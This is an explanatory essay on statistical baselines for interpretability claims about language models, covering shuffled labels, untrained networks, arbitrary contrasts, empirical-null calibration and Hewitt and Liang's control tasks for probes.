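# Arbitrary-contrast baselines for interpretability claims about large language models

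## Units, contrasts and kinds of baseline

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns an input into an output. Researchers record the numbers that a language model computes while producing text and try to work out what information those numbers carry. In much of this work, they run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as sentences about moral conduct and sentences about neutral conduct, and look for internal components that respond differently. If many components do, the researchers may conclude that the model represents morality and name the components after it.

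A large network has millions of components, and some respond to almost any difference between texts, including length, punctuation and topic. A count of responsive components therefore means little until it is compared with a baseline, which is the count that the same procedure gives for a meaningless or unrelated difference. Several kinds of baseline are in use, and they rule out different explanations.

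### What there is to measure

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers before it predicts the next token. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bat" can come to reflect the word "baseball" earlier on. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI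 from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once that layer's attention has added its share.

An activation is the value that one component takes at one token of one prompt. Inside the MLP, the vector expands into a longer list of numbers, and each entry in that list is a neuron. A unit is any component that a researcher can score separately, such as a neuron, a coordinate of the residual stream, an attention head (one of several that run in parallel within a layer), or a whole block of neurons. Neurons are natural parts of the computation because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one individually. Nothing singles out the coordinates of the residual stream in this way. Barez and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream's axes and preserve the computation,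 which would give a researcher a different set of units to name.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a large open model, gives an idea of the numbers. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 61 layers, and the MLP in each layer consists of separate blocks, or experts. The model selects 6 of 384 experts for each token and always uses one more. Each expert is 3,072 neurons wide, so the total is 61 × 385 × 3,072, or about 72 million neurons, of which some 1.3 million take part in processing any one token. A researcher who tested all 72 million at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 3.6 million to pass even if nothing distinguished the two sets of prompts. (Even "the" residual stream is a simplification here: the V4 models run four in parallel, an arrangement that *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines in the smaller V4-Flash.)

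### One study from start to finish

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond to grammar in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They borrowed the approach from brain imaging, where researchers find face-sensitive areas by comparing responses to faces with responses to other objects.

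Their prompts came from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as with "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". Two sets of prompts compared in this way form a contrast. The target contrast is the one built to isolate the concept under study.

The team ran every sentence through the model and recorded each residual-stream coordinate after every layer, at the last token. In GPT2-XL, with 48 layers of 1,600 coordinates, that makes 76,800 numbers per sentence. They dropped the signs and compared the two sets unit by unit with Welch's t-statistic:

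t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a unit's mean over one set of sentences, s² is its variance and n is the number of sentences. The formula divides the difference in means by a measure of how much the unit varies from sentence to sentence, so a small, steady difference can rank above a large, erratic one. Welch's version treats the two sets as independent groups and does not use the pairing. For each phenomenon, the team kept the top 1% of units, which is 768 units in GPT2-XL. When they repeated the selection on two separate halves of the pairs, the two lists shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon.

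Naming a unit is the least secure step, because the name comes from the researcher's description of the contrast, and the calculation gives the same result even if that description is wrong. One way to check the name is to read the text that activates the unit most. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared Herman Melville's prose with machine-written imitations, then retrieved the ten contexts that most activated each of the 50 highest-scoring neurons. Some of these supposedly literary neurons responded to short words such as "said" and "took", others to commas and conjunctions.

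### Other scores and other tools

A separation score is an alternative to the t-statistic. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks all the sentences by a neuron's activation and computes the average precision of the ranking, which is high when the sentences about the concept rank highest. Attribution estimates how much a component contributes to an output rather than how it responds to the input, either by changing the component and observing the effect or by approximating that effect from gradients. *NEAT* (2025) averages the model's last-layer vectors over example texts to get a vector for the concept, then scores a neuron's importance to that concept by switching the neuron off.

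Two other tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, have to be trained. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict a label from activations. Because it combines many units, it can pick up information that no single unit carries. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers began using sparse autoencoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They can score the features against a contrast the same way they score neurons.

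Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. The vector v is commonly the mean activation on one side of a contrast minus the mean on the other. Steering changes an activation a to a + αv, where α sets the strength.

The t-statistics, the probe and the steering vector all depend on the prompts. If the moral sentences in a contrast are also the longer ones, all three will partly reflect length.

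### Five baselines

The weakest baseline is chance. For a probe with two equally common labels, chance is 50% accuracy. Two random selections of 1% of the units share, on average, 1% of their members. This baseline accounts only for the proportions and ignores every link between units, prompts and labels, so any of those links could explain a result that beats it.

To build a shuffled-label baseline, the researcher keeps the real activations, including their outliers and the correlations between units, and randomly reassigns the labels across the prompts. A control task, which gives each word type one fixed random label, is a related baseline that detects memorising by the probe. A result that beats the shuffled baseline reflects some real difference between the two sets of prompts, but that difference may be in length or topic rather than the concept, because shuffling mixes all three across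 the sets. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for programming, respond to elements of the Python language such as the "for" loop. For all 31 elements in this test, the real response was at least seven times the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. Yet for some of these elements the two sets of prompts also differed in the surrounding code, and correcting for that moved the result for the "with" statement by 5.5 times the study's unit of noise.

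An untrained-network baseline keeps the architecture, prompts, labels and tokenizer but replaces the learned weights with random ones. Random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so a probe can score above chance. Wilam trained probes to tell a Python element in its proper role from the same token elsewhere, for instance inside a comment. They scored 0.50 with shuffled labels. With the true labels, median accuracy on the untrained network was 0.65 from the residual stream and 0.80 from the neurons, compared with above 0.99 on the trained network. The neuron probes therefore covered more than half the distance from chance to perfect accuracy without any training of the network. Beating an untrained network shows that training added something, which may be a better encoding of the concept or of whatever else separates the prompts.

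A text-only baseline leaves out the model under study. The researcher describes each prompt by its word counts, its length or another model's reading of it, and predicts the label from that description. This keeps the prompts' words, topic and any giveaways. Activations must beat the baseline's accuracy to add anything, and they sometimes fail to. Barez and colleagues cite work in which tools for reading activations predicted how a model would behave under altered conditions no better than the transcript alone. But the baseline's accuracy depends on how good the description is. A model computes its activations from the text, so a powerful enough reader of the text could in principle recover what they contain. Equal accuracy therefore does not prove that the model lacks the representation.

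An arbitrary contrast keeps the trained model, the scoring rule and the way the prompts are built, and changes only the subject of the contrast. Instead of pairing moral and neutral sentences, the researcher writes pairs that differ in something irrelevant and repeats the analysis. If this yields as many units with equally high scores, the original count had little to do with morality. The other four baselines cannot show this because each removes either the difference between the prompts or the trained model.

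### Weak and strong arbitrary contrasts

The weakest arbitrary contrast compares two random halves of one prompt set, which is the same as shuffling the labels. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only the grammatical sentences for each phenomenon, relabelled half of them "ungrammatical" and repeated their consistency check. The lists of units now shared 1.03% of their members, almost exactly the overlap expected from random picks. They conclude that trivial factors cannot explain the consistency of their units, which goes too far. The check does rule out the explanation that the same units top every list because their activations are extreme or erratic. But random halves contain no systematic difference that could replicate, whereas a contrast between long and short sentences would probably have replicated very well.

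A change of format or length is a harder test, because it creates a consistent difference that the model registers but that is unrelated to the concept. For example, the contrast could be between the same sentences with and without a closing full stop, or with and without padding in front. The effect can be large or negligible. When Wilam lengthened the prompts, the median share of length-sensitive neurons across Python elements was 2.4%, but the share was 49% for "for" and 55% for "with", partly because the study's measuring scale depends on position in the prompt.

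An even harder baseline is an unrelated difference in meaning, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes. Kryvosheieva and colleagues came close to this when they replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but not the grammar. The top units for this word swap overlapped by 13.33% with the units for agreement (the matching of subject and verb, for example). Since different types of agreement overlap with one another by 15% to 23%, they infer that the agreement units mainly track grammar. That inference is less secure because agreement units overlap by only 6% to 8% with the units for other grammatical phenomena. By this measure, agreement has more in common with a change of vocabulary than with the rest of grammar, which the random-halves baseline did not reveal.

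One unrelated contrast may be a lucky or unlucky choice, and a whole set of them is better. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a brain-imaging study of visual concepts, selects the 100 voxels (small volumes of brain) that rank highest for a concept and then scores the same voxels on unrelated concepts. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of unrelated concepts scoring at least as high as the target) / (1 + number of unrelated concepts)

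so it takes at least 19 unrelated concepts to reach 0.05. Of 260 pairings of a concept with a subject, 160 passed the activation test on generated data, and 77 passed both the activation and the specificity criteria there. The study also documents a practical hazard: some of the images generated to lack a concept, such as sky, plainly still contained it. Writers of prompts face the same risk. They also need to keep the size of the edit comparable, since pairs that differ in ten words will tend to move more units than pairs that differ in one.

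### Four different claims

"A unit responds to X" means that its activation differs between prompts with X and prompts without it. Such differences are easy to find. Enkhbayar found a significant difference between Melville and the imitations in 27,122 of 32,768 neurons, or 83%.

A unit is specific to X only if it responds more strongly to X than to arbitrary contrasts, so any claim of specificity is relative to the contrasts someone has tried. A unit that seems specific to harm when compared with an indoor/outdoor contrast may respond just as strongly to a frightening/calm contrast.

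Testing whether the model uses the unit for X requires an intervention. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 neurons selected for grammar, 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, against 3.6% for equally many random neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a smaller gap when they set their top units to zero. Accuracy on the grammar test fell by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for random units, and the drop ranged from 0.76% in one model to 20.91% in another. Random units may be too weak a control, however. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that zeroing can push a network outside its normal range of activations, and that a contrast may pick out outlier neurons whose loss would damage any ability. Units can also respond to X without the model using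 them for X. When Enkhbayar removed 50 of the most "literary" neurons, the style score of the generated text rose from 0.793 to 0.997. This result is limited evidence, because the score rests on surface features such as word length and comma density, and the paper gives its largest effect size as 1.4 in the text and 3.12 in the tables.

A value representation is an internal state that encodes what the model treats as good, bad or preferred. A unit that only tracks words like "cruel" and "theft" would pass a test of response, and quite possibly tests of specificity and use, because a model has to track moral vocabulary to continue a crime report. To distinguish the two, a researcher can keep the words the same while changing something else. Wilam did this for code by comparing the neurons that responded most to "for" in a loop with those that responded most to "for" in a comprehension, a compact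 way of building a list. The two sets shared only about a quarter of their neurons, although the token was the same. A researcher studying values could have the model choose between outcomes described without evaluative words, and check whether the unit's activation follows the choice.

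## How many units pass a test when the contrast means nothing

About 5% of a model's units would pass a test at the 5% level by chance alone. Many more usually pass when the contrast is arbitrary, because the prompts still differ in ways that affect activations. For example, changing "kitchen" to "garden" changes the input and, through it, activations in later layers. With enough sentences, a test can detect even very small changes in activation.

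### An illustrative calculation

This example uses made-up numbers to show how strongly the count of responsive units depends on the number of prompts. Take n matched pairs of prompts that differ in some irrelevant way. For a single unit, subtract its activation on one prompt of each pair from its activation on the other, which leaves n differences. Let δ be the unit's true average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A δ of 0.1 means that the contrast shifts the unit by a tenth of its ordinary variation from pair to pair. The test statistic is

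z = √n × (mean difference) / (standard deviation of the differences)

and for large n it is approximately normal, with mean √n × δ and variance 1.

Now suppose that δ varies from unit to unit and follows N(0, τ²), a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Most units move slightly, some up and some down. Across all the units, the test statistic then follows

z ~ N(0, 1 + nτ²)

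The 1 is sampling noise, which stays the same however many pairs there are. The term nτ² comes from real shifts and grows with every pair. The share of units beyond a threshold c, in either direction, is

2 × [1 − Φ(c / √(1 + nτ²))]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For τ = 0.1 this gives:

| Pairs of prompts | Standard deviation of z | Units passing at the 5% level (threshold 1.96) | Units passing a Bonferroni correction for one million units (threshold 5.45) |
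|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 17% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 55% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 85% | 59% |

The contrast is equally meaningless in every row. Given enough text, small, unspecific shifts can therefore produce a share like the one Enkhbayar reports, where 83% of neurons distinguish Melville from imitations.

The last column shows why correcting for the number of tests does not help much. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with a million units, a unit passes only if its p-value is below 0.00000005. This limits the chance that even one unit passes without a true shift. In the example, nearly every unit has a true shift, so there are almost no such false positives to remove. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of selected units that have no true shift. With 10,000 pairs, it would raise the threshold only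 from 1.96 to about 2.03 and keep 84% of the units. Both corrections are still necessary to guard against sampling noise, which produced apparent brain activity in a well-known scan of a dead salmon.

Shuffling the labels does not give a better baseline. Randomly swapping the two prompts within each pair makes every unit's expected difference zero, so about 5% of units pass whether there are 100 pairs or 10,000. With 10,000 pairs, 85% of units would pass for the contrast between kitchens and gardens, compared with 5% for the shuffled labels.

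### Why differences of exactly zero are rare

The example depends on the assumption that hardly any unit has a δ of exactly zero. Psychologists long argued over the same assumption. Meehl (1990) used "crud factor" for the tendency of everything in the social sciences to correlate with everything else. In an unpublished study, he and David Lykken had cross-tabulated 57,000 high school seniors' questionnaire answers on matters such as religion, number of siblings and whether they liked school. All 105 pairings of 15 variables were statistically significant. When they split leisure activities and school clubs into separate yes/no variables, 92% of the resulting 990 pairings were significant.

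Meehl then worked out how often a worthless theory would pass a test in such a field. He assumed that the average correlation between variables is 0.30. A researcher picks a theory and two variables at random, guesses the direction of the relationship by tossing a coin, and compares two groups of 37 people. The test detects a difference of the expected size 64% of the time, and the guessed direction is right half the time, so the theory gains support in about one attempt in three. The 5% level would be the right baseline only if unrelated variables had correlations of zero.

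Meehl limited his argument to correlational research and left out pure experiments, though he noted that Lykken thought this too cautious. A contrast between prompts resembles correlational research even though the researcher writes the prompts, because the prompts can also differ in length, topic and word frequency. The units in a layer all read from the same residual stream, so changing one word can affect most of them. Sparse-autoencoder features are a partial exception, because many of them stay at exactly zero on every prompt in a contrast and so cannot shift. The calculation above therefore suits ordinary neurons and residual-stream coordinates better.

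Brain imaging is a closer parallel, because researchers there could add data and see responses appear in more of the brain. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygenation while a person performs a task, and averaging over many repetitions reduces noise, as adding pairs of prompts does. Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues (2012), in *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics*, found that when noise was very low, a simple visual task changed the signal in over 95% of the brain. They concluded that ordinary scans show only a few active regions because of noise and overly strict models of what a response looks like.

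*Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* (Schilling, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended this to several tasks, including watching a flashing checkerboard, tapping fingers and having a palm brushed. After correction for multiple comparisons, nearly every region responded to every task, including regions not thought to be involved in it. The null came from scans of people at rest. Like a null built from shuffled labels, it tests whether a region responds at all. So we learn almost nothing about a region from the fact that it responds to the checkerboard. But the strongest responses appeared where expected, such as the occipital lobe for vision. The size of a response can therefore be informative even when nearly every region responds.

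### Taking the threshold from arbitrary contrasts

To continue the example, suppose a researcher with 1,000 pairs runs a target contrast between moral and neutral sentences, which moves units somewhat more than the arbitrary contrast does, with τ = 0.15. The variance of z is now 1 + 1,000 × 0.0225 = 23.5, and 69% of the units pass the usual threshold of 1.96, compared with 55% under the arbitrary contrast.

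The researcher can instead raise the threshold until only 5% of the units pass under the arbitrary contrast. That happens at 1.96 × √11, or about 6.5. Under the target contrast, about 18% of the units exceed 6.5. Since the arbitrary contrast alone supplies 5%, the estimated false discovery rate is 5/18, or about 28%. At the original threshold the same calculation gives 55/69, or about 81%. The general estimate for a threshold c is

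estimated false discovery rate = (mean number of units beyond c over the arbitrary contrasts) / (number of units beyond c in the target contrast)

The results of the arbitrary contrasts form an empirical null, which is a null distribution measured rather than derived from theory. An estimate based on it describes the selected set as a whole but does not identify which units to leave out. A shorter, safer list requires a higher threshold. Multiplying the Bonferroni threshold by √11 gives about 18. Under the target contrast, about 190 units in a million would exceed this threshold, while under the arbitrary contrast the chance that any would is about 5%.

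Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to judge whether a drug causes harm. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting observational studies*, repeated three published analyses on drugs that, according to product labels and the medical literature, do not cause the harm in question. One design linked 17 of 34 such drugs significantly to liver injury, in some cases as apparent protection. Each of the other two linked 33 of 46 to bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The team then modelled the estimated effect y of a new drug, on a logarithmic scale and with standard error s, as

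y ~ N(μ, σ² + s²)

where μ and σ come from the harmless drugs. This is the worked example on a different scale: σ corresponds to τ, and s² to 1/n. Before calibration all three analyses had given p-values below 0.001. Afterwards, the link between the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and liver injury kept a p-value of 0.01, while the two analyses linking the antidepressant sertraline to bleeding came out at 0.71 and 0.84.

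The fitted values of μ in the two bleeding analyses were 0.90 and 0.79, so the typical harmless drug appeared to more than double the risk. An empirical null can be off-centre as well as too wide. The same could happen in a language model if, for example, longer prompts pushed most neurons in one direction.

Schuemie and colleagues also explain why a purely random variable makes a poor control. They suggest that other foods would be good controls in a study of diet, but the last digit of a person's zip code would not, because it has none of the biases that affect real exposures. Shuffled labels likewise lack the biases that affect real contrasts.

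They fit their null to effect sizes because methods based on z-values let a large sample compensate for bias. The same problem arises in the worked example. The calibrated threshold for 100 pairs is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8. If a researcher applied it to a contrast with 10,000 pairs, 78% of the units would pass even though the contrast meant nothing. The arbitrary and target contrasts should therefore have equal numbers of pairs, or the researcher should estimate τ and recalculate the threshold. Estimating τ requires subtracting the sampling noise, 1/n, from the variance of the observed standardised shifts. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors*, an analysis of side-effect reports for four cancer drugs, fitted its null with and without separating out sampling noise, and the null was narrower with the noise separated out.

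The empirical null is older than these drug studies. In 2004 the statistician Bradley Efron proposed estimating the null from the bulk of a study's own test results, which requires no controls. The method assumes that the great majority of the tests, more than 90% in Schuemie and colleagues' account, have no real effect. For the target contrast in the example, a fit to the bulk would give a normal distribution with variance 23.5, and 5% of the units would lie beyond its threshold of 9.5. The method would also select 5% of the units for the arbitrary contrast, or for any other contrast with normally distributed shifts. It can therefore find units that stand out from the rest within one contrast, but not show whether the rest moved because of morality or because of a change in vocabulary.

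*Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) points out that Schuemie and colleagues' method is valid only if the biases follow a normal distribution whose mean and variance can be estimated correctly. That is a serious restriction with only a few dozen drugs. A language model supplies millions of values for every arbitrary contrast, so a researcher can read the threshold directly from their percentiles without assuming a particular distribution. The arbitrary contrasts must still resemble the target in everything except the concept, which is a harder requirement to meet.

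### Decoys in an audit of a language model

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, apply this kind of estimate to a language model's mistakes instead of its units. Their procedure, JANUS, begins with a list of yes/no properties of test questions, such as whether a question requires a long chain of lookups. For each property it computes the error rate on questions that have the property minus the rate on those that do not. It then shuffles the yes/no labels to make decoy properties. If L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys, and if R real properties and D decoys exceed a threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

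(L/K) × D / max(1, R)

JANUS takes the lowest threshold that keeps this at or below 10%, and then checks the surviving properties on separate questions.

The team asked Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of 160 questions about linked tables and tested ten properties. Six passed, and five of those involved long chains. The model got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. No property passed on samples from two public benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that none matters, because JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time in simulations with the same sample sizes.

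Repantis and colleagues also measured how the procedure behaves when there is nothing to find. With 41 candidate properties and 100 decoys, at least one property passed the initial threshold in 23% of simulations, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. With 1,000 decoys, the rate fell to about 10%. A small set of decoys can easily miss the occasional large value that chance produces, so there may be false findings even when the procedure estimates zero.

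JANUS uses shuffled labels as decoys, so it tests whether a property is associated with errors at all. A researcher can test specificity by keeping the formula and replacing the shuffled labels with arbitrary contrasts.

### Correlated units and the number of contrasts

A single arbitrary contrast gives a poor estimate of the null, even in a model with millions of units, because the units do not respond independently. Suppose that 5% of a million units pass on average. If the units were independent, the standard deviation of that share across arbitrary contrasts would be only 0.02 percentage points. If the correlation between any two units passing were just 0.1, it would be about 7 percentage points. Almost no units would then pass under most contrasts, but a large share would pass under a few. As Repantis and colleagues note, correlation leaves the expected count unchanged, so an average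 over many contrasts is still correct. In this example, averaging about 50 contrasts would reduce the standard error to one percentage point.

Breast cancer research shows how one shared variable can make even arbitrary sets of genes predict survival. Many studies had argued that a biological process matters in the disease because a "signature", a set of genes connected to the process, predicted how long patients survived. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested signatures unrelated to cancer on data from 295 patients. A signature of the effect of laughter after a meal and another from the brains of socially defeated mice both predicted survival. So did 77% of the random gene sets they drew, at the 5% significance level, and more than 90% of those with over 100 genes. They then compared each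 of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Only 18 of the 47 predicted survival better than 95% of the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set.

Most of this came from the rate of cell division, which predicts survival and affects the activity of much of the genome. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division, and 58% of the genes on their arrays correlated with it. When they adjusted for the index, most signatures lost much of their predictive power. Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove the problem. Length or position in the prompt could be a similar confounder in a language model, and deleting the most obvious length neurons would probably not remove it.

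*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, written in defence of one signature, argues that the unrelated signatures had modest effects, predicted no particular direction, and would fail on a second group of patients. The point about direction is fair, since predicting a direction eliminates about half of the chance successes, as in Meehl's calculation. The point about replication is weaker, because about half of 1,890 signatures from all fields of biomedicine still predicted survival in the second group of patients that Venet and colleagues examined. Cell division affects survival in every group of patients, so its effects replicate. A list of "moral" units would also replicate on new prompts if the moral sentences were again the longer ones.

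A researcher can also compute a Monte Carlo p-value for the target contrast as (1 + k) / (B + 1), where k is the number of the B arbitrary contrasts that score at least as high as the target. The brain-imaging study of visual concepts used this formula. The score can be the total count of responsive units or the response of one unit. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the target among the possible results, so the p-value is never zero. With 99 arbitrary contrasts, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. That is low enough to test one claim about the whole network, but testing a million units separately with a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level would require about 20 million arbitrary contrasts, which is impractical.

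One way around this is to record the largest response anywhere in the network for each arbitrary contrast, then compare every unit's response in the target contrast with those maxima. Repantis and colleagues do this with shuffled labels. The method accounts for correlation between units and needs few contrasts, but only very strong responses pass.

Knauer and Rodner's *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) compares ranks instead. They studied TabPFN, a model for tabular data, and used medical diagnosis codes as concepts. They ranked all 2,304 neurons by how closely each one tracked a given code, then measured how much each neuron's high rankings were concentrated on one code. Because ranks are relative, the number of neurons that respond to a code doesn't matter. In two of four prediction tasks, the best neuron-code pair was significant after a Bonferroni correction. Their calculation assumes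 that a neuron's scores for different codes are independent, and they acknowledge that this ignores the relationships between codes.

The arbitrary contrasts must go through every selection step that the target went through. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more capable models develop more similar internal representations, and reports the best match over all pairs of layers. Its null distribution uses the best match over layers from each of many permutations of the examples, so the null benefits from the same selection. According to the paper, earlier work by Gröger and colleagues found that a similar calibration largely removed the apparent growth in similarity on several standard measures, though not on measures of shared nearest neighbours. A researcher who reports moral units from the most responsive layer should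 likewise use each arbitrary contrast's own most responsive layer.

### Matching the contrasts to the target

The Monte Carlo p-value is valid only if the target would look like one more arbitrary contrast if the claim were false. The arbitrary contrasts therefore need to match the target in edit size. In the worked example, the target had τ = 0.15 and the arbitrary contrast had τ = 0.10. If each changed word adds an independent shift of the same typical size, τ² grows in proportion to the number of changed words. Moral pairs that differ in nine words and arbitrary pairs that differ in four would then produce these two values. The moral contrast would select 18% of the units at the calibrated threshold, even though none of the excess had to do with morality.

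Format, overall length and topical distance need the same care. If the moral sentences concern crime and the neutral ones housework, the arbitrary contrast should use topics about as far apart, such as cooking and football. With two kinds of cooking, fewer units would pass the test, which would make the moral contrast look special. An arbitrary contrast can also overlap with the target. Frightening scenes, for example, would probably include some violence, which would raise the baseline.

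### Real responses and false discoveries

A unit's response to kitchens and gardens is real and will recur on new sentences, so calling it a false positive seems wrong. Meehl made the same objection about his questionnaire, insisting that the correlations were "facts about the world" and not statistical errors. The objection is correct for claims that a unit responds to a contrast, and shuffled labels with a correction for multiple comparisons are enough to test those. Arbitrary contrasts test whether the response is specific, and the 28% in the worked example is a false discovery rate only for claims of specificity.

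A harder version of the objection is that a unit may respond to many things and still help to represent morality as part of a pattern across thousands of units. Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues found something similar in the brain, where responses were widespread but their shapes grouped regions into meaningful clusters that recurred from person to person. The failure of individual units to pass a calibrated threshold therefore doesn't rule out a moral representation, but it does undermine counting responsive units as evidence for one. A claim about a pattern needs a score for the whole pattern, such as a probe's accuracy, and the same score for arbitrary contrasts as a comparison.

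Calibration can also discard units that are specific. Schuemie and colleagues warn that their method probably misses many more real effects in exchange for fewer false ones. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a unit that responds to morality with δ = 0.15 and to nothing else would pass the ordinary threshold of 1.96 almost every time. It would pass the calibrated threshold of 6.5 only about 4% of the time, because that threshold reflects how much other units respond to arbitrary contrasts. Comparing the unit's response to morality with its own responses to many arbitrary contrasts would show that it is specific. This works best when the researcher has already picked a few units using separate prompts, which keeps the number of tests small.

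## Control tasks with random labels: the part-of-speech case

A probe scores a whole pattern of units at once, but it is trained on labelled examples and may learn the labels from them instead of finding them in the model's activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task to measure how much a probe can learn this way.

They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which each word in a sentence receives one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers (an older design than the transformer). Probes on these activations tag about 97% of words correctly. One explanation is that ELMo encodes each word's grammatical role in its sentence. Another is that the activations only identify the word, and the probe has learned each word's usual tag from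 almost 40,000 training sentences.

### One random tag per word

To build a control task, the researcher assigns a random tag to each word type (distinct word) in the vocabulary, and every occurrence of the word keeps that tag. Hewitt and Liang sampled the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data. If "play" is assigned the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective in both "they play chess" and "a play by Chekhov", although its real tags there are verb and noun.

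The tag of "play" does not help predict the tag of "game", so the probe has no general rule to learn. It has to identify each word from its activations and recall the tag that word had in training. The highest possible score is therefore the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus any it guesses correctly among the rest.

Shuffling the labels separately for every occurrence would not measure this. "Play" would then have unrelated tags in the training and test sentences, and a probe that had memorised all its training examples would still do no better than guessing on the test. With one fixed tag per word type, what the probe memorises in training also works in the test. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

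selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tried linear probes and multilayer perceptrons with one or two hidden layers. These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
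| Two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All six probes have similar accuracy on the real tags. On the random tags, the large multilayer probes get more than 92% right, so they could have reached most of their accuracy on the real tags by memorising. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, which was the most popular way to constrain probes, randomly switches off parts of a probe during training. It slightly lowered the selectivity of the multilayer probes.

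Low selectivity means that a probe had the capacity to memorise, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the model, but it does not prove that the probe memorised anything. In a second task, the probe had to link each word to the word it depends on grammatically, and the control task randomly linked each word type to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0% of the real links. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer the probe with the hidden layer, because a simple probe may not be able to extract some of the information.

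### Which layer is better at grammar?

Earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Selectivity reverses the order:

| Probe | Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

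With a linear probe, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and 6.0 points on the random tags between layer 1 and layer 2. The reversal thus comes entirely from the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identities are easier to recover from layer 1 because it is closer to the input, and that probes on that layer rely on them more. If so, layer 1's slightly higher accuracy on the real tags may have little to do with grammar.

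That is plausible, but the numbers do not establish that layer 2 encodes parts of speech better, because a layer could make words harder to identify without making their grammar clearer. The reversal is also less general than Hewitt and Liang say. They describe layer 2 as more selective for every probe on both tasks, but their bilinear probe on grammatical links has a selectivity of 6.7 for layer 1 and 6.2 for layer 2.

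### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate of H(T | R). On this view, restricting a probe only makes the measurement worse, and there is no difference between learning the task and extracting the information.

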